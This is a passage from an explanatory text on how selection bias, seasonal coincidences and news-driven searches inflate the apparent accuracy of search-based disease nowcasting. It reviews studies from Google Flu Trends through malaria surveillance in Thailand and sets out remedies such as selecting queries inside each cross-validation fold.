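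Researchers who study gene activity ran into this problem years before Google Flu Trends. They had measured thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples and wanted to diagnose cancer from a handful of those genes. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined two well-known datasets. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 of them from tumors. The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples from patients with one of two types of leukemia.

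Ambroise and McLachlan added genes one at a time to a standard classification rule and measured its error in two ways. When they chose the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the rule, the error with three genes was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukemia data. When they chose the genes again in every round, without the left-out samples, the errors were about 15% and 5%.

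They also randomly split the colon samples in half 50 times. Each time, they chose genes for a different kind of rule on one half and tested the rule on the other. The average test error was never below 17.5%, however many genes they kept.

Testing on separate data doesn't prevent overstated accuracy if those data were also used to choose the variables. Xiong and colleagues tested a three-gene rule on held-out leukemia samples and reported no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan pointed out that Xiong's team had picked the three genes using every sample, including the held-out ones.

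To see how large the bias could be, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the "tumor" and "normal" labels on the colon samples so that they carried no information about the tissue. They did this 20 times, selecting genes afresh after each shuffle. Cross-validation that did not repeat the selection in each fold gave an error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. Repeating the selection raised the error to between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% expected from assigning 40 "tumor" and 22 "normal" labels at random.

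An analyst could run a similar check on search data by having the program match queries to a false flu series. Shifting the whole flu series by several months would preserve the week-to-week dependence that makes chance matches so close. Shuffling individual weeks would destroy that dependence and make the check too easy to pass.

The bias was smaller for leukemia, where the two types are easier to tell apart. It almost disappeared from the colon data when Ambroise and McLachlan removed six samples with doubtful labels, leaving only cases that were easy to classify. Luck has less effect when the real signal is strong, so the bias should be smaller for a disease that prompts many people to search than for one that prompts few.

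Choosing predictors by correlation can make even random predictors look accurate. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* cite a textbook simulation with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 random predictors. The predictors are unrelated to the classes, so the true error rate of any method is 50%. The simulation uses all 50 samples to choose the 100 predictors most correlated with the classes, then cross-validates a rule that gives each sample the class of its nearest neighbor. The average error over 50 simulations was 3%. In a group of 10 samples like those left out during cross-validation, the chosen predictors had an average correlation of 0.28 with the classes, when it should have been zero.

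The course notes also give an error of 3% for a variant with 200 people and the 20 best of 1,000 random measurements. This looks like a mistake, because those 20 measurements can separate 200 people only moderately well. A rough calculation puts the error at about 20%, which would still be less than half the true rate of 50%. When Stanford repeated the selection within each round, the estimate was close to the true rate.

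### Selecting inside each fold

The remedy is to treat the choice of queries as part of fitting the model. For search data, with the weeks divided into parts (called folds), the procedure is:

1. Divide the record into blocks of consecutive weeks, preferably whole seasons.
2. Set one block aside. Using only the other blocks, rank all the candidate queries, decide how many to keep, and fit the model.
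3. Predict the disease figures in the block set aside, and record the errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every block has had its turn, then average the errors.
5. Run the whole selection once more on all the data to get the model for actual use, and report the average from step 4 as its expected error.

Step 2 may need its own smaller cross-validation within the remaining blocks to decide how many queries to keep. This multiplies the amount of computation, which matters when the pool holds millions of queries.

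Each round will usually choose a different set of queries. In the gene studies, Ambroise and McLachlan expected the sets to have at most a few genes in common. The average error therefore measures how well the selection procedure works, not how good any one set is. If the sets differ greatly, small changes in the data are determining which queries enter the model.

An analyst can safely filter queries before dividing the data into blocks if the filtering doesn't use the disease figures. For example, the analyst may drop queries that hardly anyone types. Dropping queries that correlate poorly with flu does use those figures, so it belongs in step 2.

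Even this procedure sometimes uses later seasons to predict earlier ones. To know how a nowcast would have done in real time, an analyst needs rolling-origin evaluation, which uses only data from before each prediction.

### Other ways the test data can leak in

Choosing the queries on the full series inflates accuracy the most. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* also describes a milder form of the error, in which researchers build several candidate lists from the training samples alone but use the validation samples to pick the best one. The equivalent in search data is to rank queries on past seasons, try lists of every length from 1 to 100 on the test season, and report the best score. The inflation is usually modest because lists of similar length, such as 44 and 45 queries, give almost the same estimates, so trying 100 lengths is like making far fewer separate attempts.

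A different problem arises when cross-validation programs assign observations to folds at random, as many do. This is sensible for tissue samples but not for weeks. If week 10 is in the test fold, weeks 9 and 11 will probably be in the training data. A query that happens to match flu in weeks 9 and 11 will probably match it in week 10 as well, because both series change slowly. With a week-to-week correlation of 0.91, averaging the flu figures for the two neighboring weeks would give a correlation of 0.95 with the missing one, without any search data. Leaving out whole seasons mostly prevents neighboring weeks from inflating accuracy in this way, but selecting queries inside each fold can't.

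Bias can also enter after the modelling is finished, when researchers choose which score to report. They often try several models and several lags (the number of weeks by which searches run ahead of the disease figures). Five models, four lags and three test seasons produce 60 scores. If the researchers quote the best one in the abstract, it will be partly due to luck, even if every score was calculated on data the model had never used. The scores will be similar to one another, so the inflation is less than for 60 independent attempts, but readers can't judge it unless the researchers report how many combinations they tried.

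Even when search terms are chosen from a large pool, a model can be tested fairly on data that played no part in the choice. Tran and Sakuma (2019), in *Seasonal-adjustment Based Feature Selection Method for Predicting Epidemic*, started with 2.5 million search terms from Yahoo! Japan and ten infectious diseases. They chose terms and fitted models on 80% of the data and used the rest only to evaluate the finished models. For seven of the ten diseases, their method was more accurate than every alternative they tried. Its correlation for herpangina, a childhood throat infection, was 0.98, but that is one of their best results, so seven out of ten is a better guide to how the method would do on another disease.

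### What lasso and ridge penalties correct

With more queries than weeks, ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect solutions, nearly all of them useless. Penalized regression gets around this by charging the model for large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β to minimize

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (penalty)

Lasso's penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values |β|, and ridge's is the sum of their squares β². Elastic Net, which Google's engineers tested after the winter of 2012–13, uses both. The analyst usually picks λ, the strength of the penalty, by cross-validation.

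Lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it selects queries and fits the model in one step. Ridge keeps every query but shrinks its coefficient. For example, suppose all variables are standardized and two queries are uncorrelated with each other. One tracks the disease, with a correlation of 0.80, and the other matches it by chance, with a correlation of 0.46. A lasso penalty of 0.5 reduces the first coefficient to 0.30 and removes the second query. A ridge penalty strong enough to halve the coefficients leaves them at 0.40 and 0.23.

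Both penalties improve on a simple sum by making the estimates more stable. Smaller coefficients reduce the effect of chance fluctuations in any one query, and ridge also spreads the weight over groups of similar queries.

But the penalties act on the size of a coefficient, and chance can produce large coefficients. As lasso's penalty is relaxed, the query with the highest correlation enters the model first. With 12 effective observations, a random query with a correlation of 0.95 would enter before one related to the disease with a correlation of 0.80. Tran and Sakuma likewise note that Elastic Net doesn't guarantee that the terms it selects are related to the disease.

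Fan and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 160 observations and 400 variables, of which only four mattered. Lasso, with its penalty set by ten-fold cross-validation, kept all four real variables and 31 irrelevant ones. The fitted correlation was 0.84, below their benchmark of 0.88 for what 35 variables could reach by chance. Lasso shrinks the coefficients of the real variables along with the rest, so cross-validation tends to select a weaker penalty, which reduces the shrinkage but also admits irrelevant variables. When Fan and colleagues instead stopped adding variables once the fit no longer beat chance, they kept 15, including all four real ones.

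An analyst who only wants good predictions may tolerate some irrelevant variables with small coefficients, but lasso's penalty does not correct an inflated accuracy estimate. If someone takes the 100 best matches from Google Correlate for the whole period and then gives them to lasso, the candidates were chosen partly using data from the test weeks, and no value of λ can undo that. Every step, including the query selection, the lasso fit and the choice of λ, has to use only the training weeks in each cross-validation split.

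### Bias and breakdown

A model can also fail because a real relationship changes. Tran and Sakuma write that news coverage can briefly disturb a search term's volume, and that a gradual change in who uses the search engine can shift it over years. Neither would mean that the original accuracy figure was wrong, because the relationship weakened only after it was measured.

The original Google Flu Trends model had performed well on 2007–08 data that was not used to build it, so its failure in the spring of 2009 was mostly due to a change in the relationship between searches and flu. Selection bias may have inflated the replacement model's high score for that spring.

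Better testing removes selection bias from the reported accuracy but doesn't improve the model. Even a perfectly tested model can break down later, and the only protection is to keep checking its estimates against official figures and update the model when the two diverge.

An analyst can separate selection bias from breakdown by calculating three scores. Suppose a model's correlation is 0.95 over its selection period, 0.85 over the same period when the queries are chosen within each cross-validation fold, and 0.70 over the following two years. The first drop, of 0.10, is mainly selection bias, since both scores cover the same weeks and therefore the same disease activity and searches. The second drop, of 0.15, is breakdown, apart from any effect of the later years being easier or harder to predict.

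This comparison misses coincidental matches from queries about other things that happen every winter. Such a query will match flu in the season left out as well as in the seasons used to choose it.

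## Why do unrelated queries track an epidemic, and can they be screened out?

Many of the queries that best track flu are unrelated to it but share its season. Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, asked Google Correlate for the 100 American queries that best matched CDC's ILI series from June 2004 to March 2009. Only 21 concerned flu-like illness. Nearly 30 contained the words "spring training", baseball's preseason, and many others concerned spring break, a holiday that American students take around March. The 100 also included "golf dome", "wrestling singlets" and "banff film festival".

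### How a shared calendar produces a match

American flu usually peaked in February during those years, and spring training runs from February to late March, so both series climbed through the winter and collapsed by summer. To see how strong a correlation this can produce, suppose that flu and a query each follow a smooth yearly wave and that their peaks are d weeks apart. Their correlation is

cos(2πd/52)

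which is 1 if the peaks coincide, 0.97 if they are two weeks apart and 0.89 if they are four weeks apart. Real series also contain movements that don't repeat every year. If the yearly wave accounts for a share a of the variation in flu and a share b of the variation in the query, and the rest is unrelated, the correlation becomes

√(ab) × cos(2πd/52)

With a = 0.7, b = 0.9 and peaks two weeks apart, that is 0.77, without a single sick person having typed the query.

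A longer record doesn't screen out seasonal queries such as those about baseball, because spring training starts every February. It does help with chance matches, since two random series that match over one winter will probably diverge over ten. Testing a query in nine regions doesn't screen out baseball queries either, because all nine follow the same baseball season.

Such a query does carry some information, because it shows the time of year and flu is seasonal. But it can't show whether this winter is worse than the last one. Hansen and colleagues point out that it would be useless in an outbreak outside the normal season, and that a change in the high school basketball schedule would change the flu estimate.

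### Subtracting the usual season

Hansen and colleagues' remedy is to remove the normal seasonal pattern from the flu figures before looking for matches. They modelled the pattern in two ways. The Serfling model, which epidemiologists have used since the 1960s, fits a straight-line trend and one smooth yearly wave:

y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ sin(2πt/52) + β₃ cos(2πt/52) + ε_t

Here y_t is the ILI figure in week t. The alternative is a yearly average, which takes the mean of the same calendar week over N seasons:

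ŷ_t = (1/N) × Σ y_((t mod 52) + 52i), for i = 0 to N − 1

With either model, the residual is the actual figure minus the expected one, y_t − ŷ_t. Each query's score is its correlation with the residual. If ILI is normally 3% in the second week of February and reaches 5% one year, the residual is 2 percentage points. Searches for "flu symptoms" should be unusually high that week too, while searches for spring training should be about the same as in any other February.

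When Hansen and colleagues re-ranked the 100 queries using the yearly average, 19 of the top 21 concerned illness, and all 21 illness queries were in the top 23. Ranking by the Serfling residual worked no better than Google Correlate's original order, and sometimes worse, probably because real flu seasons peak more sharply than the smooth wave in the Serfling model. The model leaves that sharper peak in the residual every winter, and a query about spring training can still match it.

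### Why did seasonal queries give the lowest error?

Better-looking queries did not always give better estimates. Hansen and colleagues tested their rankings on data from April 2009 to July 2015, refitting a lasso model each week on the latest 104 weeks. Some versions used only searches, while others also included ILI figures from the previous 3 or 52 weeks. Besides ranking queries by the residual, they tried the reverse, favoring queries that matched the seasonal pattern itself. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) in the units of their ILI series:

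| Queries in the model | Searches only | With 3 past weeks | With 52 past weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| All 100 | 0.416 | 0.314 | 0.310 |
| Best by residual from yearly average | 0.390 | 0.310 | 0.309 |
| Best by match to the Serfling wave | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.280 |

When the model used only searches, ranking queries by the residual gave the lowest error. When it also used past ILI, the most seasonal queries did best, by about 0.03. The model with 3 past weeks used 11 of these queries, only 4 of which concerned illness, while the model with 52 past weeks used 5, 3 of which concerned illness.

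Hansen and colleagues suggest that models with past ILI do well when flu is strongly seasonal, and that flu was strongly seasonal in their data. One possible explanation is that the latest official figures already reflect how severe the season is, but three weeks of them do not show whether it is December, when flu usually rises, or March, when it usually falls. A query about spring training can supply the date. The model had no seasonal term, so the queries may have been serving as one. Adding the sine and cosine from the Serfling model directly would test this. If that reduced the error as much as the seasonal queries did, the queries would have added only information about the time of year.

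The data do not entirely fit this explanation. The test period included the autumn wave of the 2009 pandemic, which peaked months before flu normally does, so at least one year departed from the usual season. That year may have had little effect on an average over six years. Queries that best matched the yearly average are also seasonal, but their error was 0.298 with 3 past weeks and 0.311 with 52, so using more past weeks did not consistently help.

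Hansen and colleagues also appear to have used the test period to decide how many queries to include. They added queries from the top of each ranking and kept the number that scored best, and they describe no separate data for this step. The number depended on which score they used. For Google Correlate's original ranking without past ILI, 33 queries gave the lowest error, but 86 gave the highest correlation.

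The winning error of 0.280 is therefore probably too low. However, choosing the best list length in the same way for Google Correlate's own ranking reduced the error by only 0.001 to 0.003 compared with using all 100 queries. The advantage of 0.03 is much larger, so some of it may be real, though very short lists vary more, which makes a lucky choice more likely.

### Seasonal adjustment with 2.5 million candidates

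Ranking by the residual worked on a list that Google Correlate had already cut to 100 good matches, but it failed when Tran and Sakuma tried it on their 2.5 million Yahoo! Japan search terms. Only 6 of the 99 terms it selected for influenza named the disease, a symptom or a treatment. For fifth disease, a childhood rash, 3 of 51 did, and for the other eight diseases none did.

The size of the pool probably explains the failure. The residual is what remains after removing the most predictable part of the series, so it is noisy, and many of the millions of terms will match it by chance. In the list of 100, the residual was needed only to separate flu queries from other winter queries.

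Tran and Sakuma's own method also removes the season, but then uses it as a second test. They split the logit of each disease series, and of each search series, into three parts that multiply together:

logit(y_t) = trend × seasonal × irregular

The trend is a moving average over 52 weeks. The seasonal part is the typical pattern within a year, and the irregular part is whatever remains. A term's seasonal score is the correlation between its seasonal part and the disease's, or zero if that correlation is negative. They then score the term separately for predicting the trend and the irregular part:

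trend score = correlation between changes in the two trends × seasonal score

irregular score = correlation between the two irregular parts × seasonal score

A spring training query could pass the seasonal test but should have a low correlation with the irregular part of flu. A term that matched the irregular part by luck would probably have the wrong season. In the fifth disease data, searches about junior soccer in Mie prefecture and for videos of a Japanese actress matched the trend and irregular parts about as well as "fifth disease pregnant" or better, but they ranked lower because their seasonal scores were low.

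For influenza, the four methods that Tran and Sakuma compared gave these results on the final 94 weeks, which none of them had used for selection:

| Selection method | Terms related to flu | Correlation | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Google Flu Trends method | 7 of 7 | 0.95 | 92 |
| Elastic Net | 9 of 27 | 0.99 | 58 |
| Residual ranking | 6 of 99 | 0.77 | 45 |
| Tran and Sakuma | 40 of 40 | 0.99 | 30 |

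The 40 terms consist of 28 for the trend and 12 for the irregular part, and some appear in both. The percentage error is symmetric. It divides each miss by the average size of the estimate and the true value, so quiet summer weeks count as much as the peak. This is how residual ranking could have the lowest correlation but not the largest percentage error.

Methods that chose more relevant queries were not always more accurate. The Google Flu Trends method chose only flu terms and had the largest percentage error, while Elastic Net reached a correlation of 0.99 even though two-thirds of its queries were unrelated. Tran and Sakuma's method did well on both relevance and accuracy for influenza, although its correlation only tied with Elastic Net's. It also tied on correlation for hand, foot and mouth disease, and was ahead for five of the ten diseases.

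It also let through some unrelated terms. For chickenpox, 3 of the 10 terms chosen for the trend were about the disease, and the rest included "electric toothbrush" and the lyrics of a pop song. For pharyngoconjunctival fever, an eye and throat infection, the list included "riders jacket" and "hachioji castle". Tran and Sakuma concluded that searches work best for diseases with many patients and a strong seasonal pattern.

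### Estimating deceptiveness

All the methods so far assess a query by how its search volume changes over time. Another approach is to consider what the query means, assuming that one about fever is more likely to keep tracking flu than one about a toothbrush. Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) built this assumption into the model fitting in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*.

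Priedhorsky and colleagues started from a quantity called deceptiveness, the share of a search-based estimate that rests on coincidence rather than a real link to the disease. It ranges from 0 (all real links) to 1 (all coincidence). Deceptiveness is not defined by a query's meaning, but nobody can observe it for a real query, because that would require knowing why people searched. The researchers therefore used the distance in meaning between the query and the disease as a stand-in.

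They measured that distance with Wikipedia's categories. Every article belongs to one or more categories, which belong to broader ones. Starting from the article "Influenza", they counted how many levels they had to climb before reaching a category that also contained the other article. "Infection" is at distance 2, because two steps up from "Influenza" lead to the category of infectious diseases, which also holds "Infection". Distances ran from 1 to 7, and they converted a distance d into estimated deceptiveness g with

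g = 0.9 × (d − 1)/6 + 0.05

so that g rises in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.95.

Ordinary ridge regression charges every query the same price for a large coefficient. Priedhorsky and colleagues gave each query i its own price κᵢ, and chose the coefficients to minimize

(sum of squared errors) + λ × Σ κᵢβᵢ²

In three versions, κ was equal to g, g² or g⁴. In a fourth, κ was 0.1 for queries with g of 0.35 or less and 1 for all others.

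Suppose two queries, at distances 1 and 7, have identical curves. Ordinary ridge regression gives them equal coefficients. The weighted penalty makes their coefficients inversely proportional to κ, so with κ = g² the closer query's coefficient is 361 times the distant one's (0.9025/0.0025).

The method shrinks a distant query's coefficient much less when no other query has a similar curve. With the λ of 150.9 that Priedhorsky and colleagues used and three years of weekly data, a query at distance 7 that is uncorrelated with all the others keeps about 53% of its unpenalized coefficient. The penalty mostly affects which of several similar queries gets the most weight, and it doesn't remove an unrelated query with a distinctive curve.

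### What did knowing the deceptiveness gain?

The experiment covered five American flu seasons, from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted models on one, two or three of the first three seasons and tested them on the last two without refitting. They used three kinds of input:

- 500 artificial series, made by mixing real ILI figures with random noise, media spikes, slow drift and yearly cycles, so that the true deceptiveness was known. Some of the disturbances began only after the training seasons, where no correlation could have revealed them.
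- 457 search strings, which a program derived from the titles of Wikipedia articles that "Influenza" links to.
- 349 Google search topics. A topic groups searches that Google's software judges to be about the same thing, and the researchers matched topics to articles by hand.

They also corrupted the deceptiveness values to varying degrees by mixing in the value of another input chosen at random. If knowing the deceptiveness helps, this should make the estimates worse.

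In the fifth season, the weighted models with accurate or nearly accurate values had a median error (RMSE) of 0.35 percentage points, 24% lower than the 0.46 for ordinary ridge. These medians pool the artificial series with the real searches, and the artificial series improved most. Across all the accuracy scores, the weighted models did a median of 2.1 times better than ordinary ridge on artificial series but only 1.06 times better on search topics, and some topic models got worse. The realistic gain for search topics is therefore closer to 6% than to 24%.

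Priedhorsky and colleagues give two plausible reasons for the gap. First, they knew the true deceptiveness of the artificial series, but for the real candidates they had only Wikipedia distance, which is a rough guide. Second, the real candidates all came from articles linked to influenza, which would have excluded "spring training", so there were few highly deceptive ones to penalize.

Part of the improvement may have been unrelated to deceptiveness. Weighted models with badly spoiled values still had a median error of 0.41, below ordinary ridge's 0.46. Every κ was at most 1 and most were well below it, while λ was the same for all the models, so the weighted models penalized coefficients less overall. That alone could have lowered the error. Comparing each weighted model with a ridge model that had its own best λ would separate the two effects. The further fall from 0.41 to 0.35 with better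 values is stronger evidence that deceptiveness itself mattered, although a few of the spoiled models had very large errors, up to 2.7.

### Filtering queries with word embeddings

In *Enhancing Feature Selection Using Word Embeddings*, Lampos, Zou and Cox (2017) filtered queries by meaning before fitting a model. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They trained theirs on about 215 million British tweets, with 512 numbers per word, on the theory that tweets and searches use similarly informal language. A query's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, leaving out common words such as "the".

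They described the idea of having flu with six positive terms ("#flu", "fever", "flu", "flu medicine", "gp" and "hospital") and three negative ones ("bieber", "ebola" and "wikipedia"). The singer Justin Bieber is there because of "Bieber fever", a popular name for his fans' enthusiasm. A query's score is

S = (sum of its similarities to the positive terms) / (sum of its similarities to the negative terms + 0.001)

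where each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A query equally close to all nine terms would score about 2. The average over 35,572 queries was 2.165, and the filter kept those more than one standard deviation above it, at about 2.36.

Lampos and colleagues then estimated ILI in England over three seasons, from 2012–13 to 2014–15, training on all the weeks before each season. They kept queries whose correlation with past ILI exceeded a threshold, with or without the filter, and gave them to Elastic Net. The table shows the mean absolute error in cases per 100,000 people:

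| Minimum correlation with past ILI | Correlation only | Correlation and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.86 | 2.77 |
| 0.10 | 4.64 | 2.21 |
| 0.20 | 3.86 | 2.12 |
| 0.30 | 2.20 | 1.88 |
| 0.40 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.35 |
| 0.60 | 2.58 | 2.96 |

Comparing the best result in each column gives the 12% improvement that Lampos and colleagues report, which was not statistically significant. With a more flexible model, a Gaussian process, the best error fell from 2.20 to 1.57, a significant improvement of 28.7%. But choosing queries by meaning could not replace choosing them by correlation, as the best list chosen by meaning alone had an error of 3.01 with Elastic Net.

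The filter greatly reduced the error when the correlation threshold was loose and slightly increased it when the threshold was strict. Across thresholds from 0.10 to 0.50, the error ranged from 1.88 to 2.35 with the filter and from 2.14 to 4.64 without it. This makes the filter more useful than the 12% suggests, because an analyst working in real time doesn't know which threshold will work best.

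The filter also removed some queries that could have caused large errors. In the third week of the 2012–13 season, the correlation-only model's estimate was much too high, and a search about a celebrity made up an estimated 47.52% of it. The filter dropped that query, along with "heating oil" and "snow rock". It also dropped some queries that mention flu but suggest curiosity or vaccination more than illness, such as "flu season" and "swine flu vaccine side effects".

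The exact wording of the description mattered little. Two other descriptions of flu infection gave errors of 1.86 and 1.79, and a general description of health gave 2.24. Describing a stomach infection instead raised the error to 5.22, as expected if the filter selects queries by their meaning.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lampos and colleagues chose the best thresholds by looking at errors in the test seasons. They did this both with and without the filter, so the comparison is fairer, but neither error is an unbiased estimate. The embeddings also come from tweets posted between February 2014 and March 2016, so a real system in 2012 could not have used them. This is look-ahead, though probably a mild form, since the program learns from the tweets how people use words, not how many people had flu in a given week.

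### Relevant queries that still fail

Someone screening queries by meaning would have no obvious reason to reject "flu contagious". Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted five models, each using a single query about contagion: "how long are you contagious", "flu contagious", "how long am i contagious", "influenza contagious" and "when are you contagious". All five fitted ILI well over the three seasons from 2011–12 to 2013–14, but severely overestimated the peaks of the next two seasons.

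Both queries that name flu were among the 21 illness queries that Hansen and colleagues' ranking moved to the top. The other three could come from someone with any infection. All five have a sensible connection with being ill, so a person checking the list would probably keep them. But if people become more inclined to look up how long they are contagious, the estimate rises even if flu has not increased. A slow change of this kind would make the estimated level of flu wrong but leave its timing about right.

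Tran and Sakuma divide flu searches into self-diagnosis ("influenza headache"), treatment ("influenza medicine") and exploration ("influenza infectiousness" or "influenza epidemic"). Exploratory searches are about flu, but healthy people may well make them. A filter for the word "influenza" would accept all of these examples, and even a good embedding may put "influenza medicine" and "influenza epidemic" close together.

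Culotta (2010), in *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, found that use of the phrase "flu shot" had a correlation above 0.90 with flu rates. He still considered it a poor term to monitor, because a vaccination campaign or a policy announcement could make it spike without a rise in illness.

### Searches that follow the news

News coverage can make many healthy people search at once. In his doctoral thesis, *Web data mining for public health purposes* (2017), Hansen traces this concern to Eysenbach's 2006 study, which warned of an "epidemic of fear". *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) describes research by Towers and colleagues on American interest in Ebola. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding past news coverage improves predictions based on past searches alone, and found that news was a significant driver of searches.

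Even searches for symptoms can follow the news. According to *Information Seeking Responses To News Of Local COVID-19 Cases* (2020), searches for "coronavirus", "coronavirus symptoms" and "hand sanitizer" rose immediately after an American state announced its first case, when hardly anyone there was known to have the disease. The increase soon faded, even as governments took increasingly strong measures.

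*Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Vieira and colleagues, 2021) compared American searches for "flu" during the 2009 flu pandemic with news coverage and confirmed cases. Searches had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of news reports but only 0.27 with confirmed cases. News coverage peaked in late April, while cases reached their highest peak in the autumn, when both coverage and searches had fallen a long way.

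Mesquita and colleagues then grouped 49 flu-related search terms by the shape of their curves during the pandemic, without regard to meaning. One group followed cases fairly well (a correlation of 0.78) but also correlated with the news (0.60). Another followed the news (0.83) and had almost no relation to cases (0.16). It would not have been possible to tell from the words alone which term belonged where. "Flu treatment" was in the group that followed cases, while "oseltamivir", the name of a flu drug, was in the one that followed the news. Mesquita and colleagues suggest that journalists name the drug and patients don't remember it. "Fever" and "cough" were in neither group.

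This suggests screening terms differently, by keeping those that followed cases when cases and news diverged. Mesquita and colleagues tried this on ordinary flu seasons between 2014 and 2019, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth. In a linear model, the terms that had followed cases in 2009 gave an R² about 0.1 higher than all 49 terms did. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the same selection raised R² from 0.81 to 0.86.

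The terms were selected years before the test, so the test data could not have influenced the selection. But Mesquita and colleagues rescaled every season, including the one they were predicting, to have the same average and spread. This removes differences in severity between seasons, so the test could not have detected an overestimate like Google's in 2012–13. They also report a much larger gain for Spain's second wave of COVID-19, where R² in the linear model was 0.96 with the selected terms and 0.46 with all of them. This is weaker evidence, because the test wave began in June 2020 and they grouped the terms using data up to September.

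An analyst can also keep the terms and try to discount the effect of the news. Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, did this for eight countries. They assumed that a combined score for symptom and coronavirus searches, g, is the sum of a part from infected people and a part from worried people, and that the infected part is γg, where γ lies between 0 and 1. To estimate γ for each day, they:

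1. Predicted the day's search score from the scores of the two days before, using a model fitted to the previous 56 days, and recorded the error ε₁.
2. Repeated the prediction with the share of news articles about COVID-19 on that day and the two before it as extra inputs, and recorded the error ε₂.
3. Set γ = ε₂/ε₁ if the news had reduced the error, and γ = 1 if it had not.

If the error is 0.05 without the news and 0.04 with it, γ is 0.8, and the method removes 20% of that day's score. After smoothing γ over a week, Lampos and colleagues found that the discount lowered the scores by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of each country's peak, and by 3.3% at other times.

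The formula is rough because it measures how much the news helps to predict the next day's searches, rather than the share of searchers who are healthy. A sudden burst of worry should show up clearly. But if worry stayed high for months, yesterday's searches would already predict today's, the news would add little, and γ would stay close to 1 even if most of the searchers were well. The formula could therefore miss a season-long surge like the one Google blamed for its errors in 2012–13. It could also remove searches prompted by real illness, because journalists write more when more people fall ill.

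Nobody knew the true number of infections in early 2020, so Lampos and colleagues could check the discount only against imperfect measures. For England, they compared the weekly scores with the share of positive results in a swab-testing scheme run by family doctors. The scheme included many patients without COVID-19 symptoms. The discount raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.86.

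## Do terms chosen by experts avoid the problem?

Terms chosen by experts are less likely to match disease data by coincidence than terms a program picks from millions of queries, but past disease data usually influence the experts' choices too. Suppose a doctor suggests ten terms and none has a real link with the disease. The best match would typically have a correlation about 1.5 standard errors above zero. With the equivalent of 12 independent observations, that is a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best of 50 million queries.

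A doctor can also give a reason for each term, which others can judge before anyone calculates a correlation. Nobody would propose "banff film festival" as a flu term, so an expert list largely avoids queries that match the disease only because they peak in the same season.

Sometimes researchers have no alternative to choosing terms by judgment. In *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information*, Aiken, McGough and colleagues (2020) studied five outbreaks, including Zika in Colombia and plague in Madagascar. A new outbreak has no history of cases to match, and Google Correlate did not cover these countries, so they used "common sense" terms such as "zika sintomas". In Colombia, when official counts ran two weeks late, using eight such terms with the latest count, rather than the count alone, cut the typical error (RMSE) from 1,177 to 823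 cases a week.

A term chosen for a good reason can still track disease poorly. In *Using Google Trends for Influenza Surveillance in South China* (2013), Kang, Zhong and colleagues chose seven search terms for Guangdong province from common knowledge and the definition of influenza-like illness (ILI). Between 2008 and 2011, searches for "fever" correlated with ILI at 0.73, but searches for "flu" correlated at only 0.14. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the Chinese word for flu is a professional term. Searches for "H1N1" peaked in May 2009, when the news first reported the virus in the province, but local cases peaked in November.

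### Malaria in Thailand

Ocampo, Chunara and Brownstein (2013), in *Using search queries for malaria surveillance, Thailand*, compared doctors' terms with terms found by correlation. They had monthly national case counts for 2005 to 2009, which they read off graphs from the World Health Organization. They kept 2009 for testing and built four models on the 48 months before it:

- **Microscopy:** three queries about microscopy, which laboratories use to diagnose malaria. Google Correlate had returned them as matches for the case counts.
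- **Physician:** Thai doctors supplied ten terms. Ocampo and colleagues kept those with a correlation above 0.6 and entered them into Google Correlate to find others, which gave 17 queries in all.
- **Automatic:** 58 queries, added in order of their correlation with cases, whatever their subject. Some concerned Buddhism.
- **Stepwise:** 12 queries, left after a program had removed the least useful of 20 health-related queries from Google Correlate.

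The stepwise model gave each query its own coefficient, while the others added their queries together, as Google Flu Trends did. In the table, "overall" covers all five years and "2009" covers only the validation year. For cross-validation, Ocampo and colleagues tested on each of the five years in turn and averaged the five correlations.

| Model | Queries | Overall | 2009 | Cross-validation | AIC |
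|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 3 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 760 |
| Physician | 17 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 808 |
| Automatic | 58 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 743 |
| Stepwise | 12 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 586 |

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, weighs how well a model fits against how many parameters it has. Its formula is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed data. A lower AIC is better. By this measure the stepwise model won easily, and it also had the highest overall correlation, yet it did worst in 2009. AIC charges for the coefficients in the model but not for the search through Google's database that produced the 20 candidates, so it could not correct for luck in that search.

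Doctors supplied ten terms for the physician model, but the model had 17, so at least seven came from Google Correlate. Ocampo and colleagues nevertheless write that doctors had picked or approved every query. Filtering the original ten for a correlation of at least 0.6 probably did little harm. With the equivalent of 12 independent observations, a meaningless term would pass about one time in 50, and the chance that at least one of ten would pass is only about one in six. Looking for more terms in Google Correlate meant searching a far larger pool, where chance matches are more likely.

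### How much can one test year show?

It isn't certain that 2009 was a clean test for the automatic model. Ocampo and colleagues added queries until the model best fitted "out-of-sample" cases, but did not specify which cases these were. If they were the 2009 cases, the test data were used to choose the number of queries, and the 0.92 is too high. They were more probably months left out in turn from 2005 to 2008, because Ocampo and colleagues write that they used the validation data only to assess accuracy, and the procedure they cite, from Ginsberg and colleagues, used left-out parts of the fitting period.

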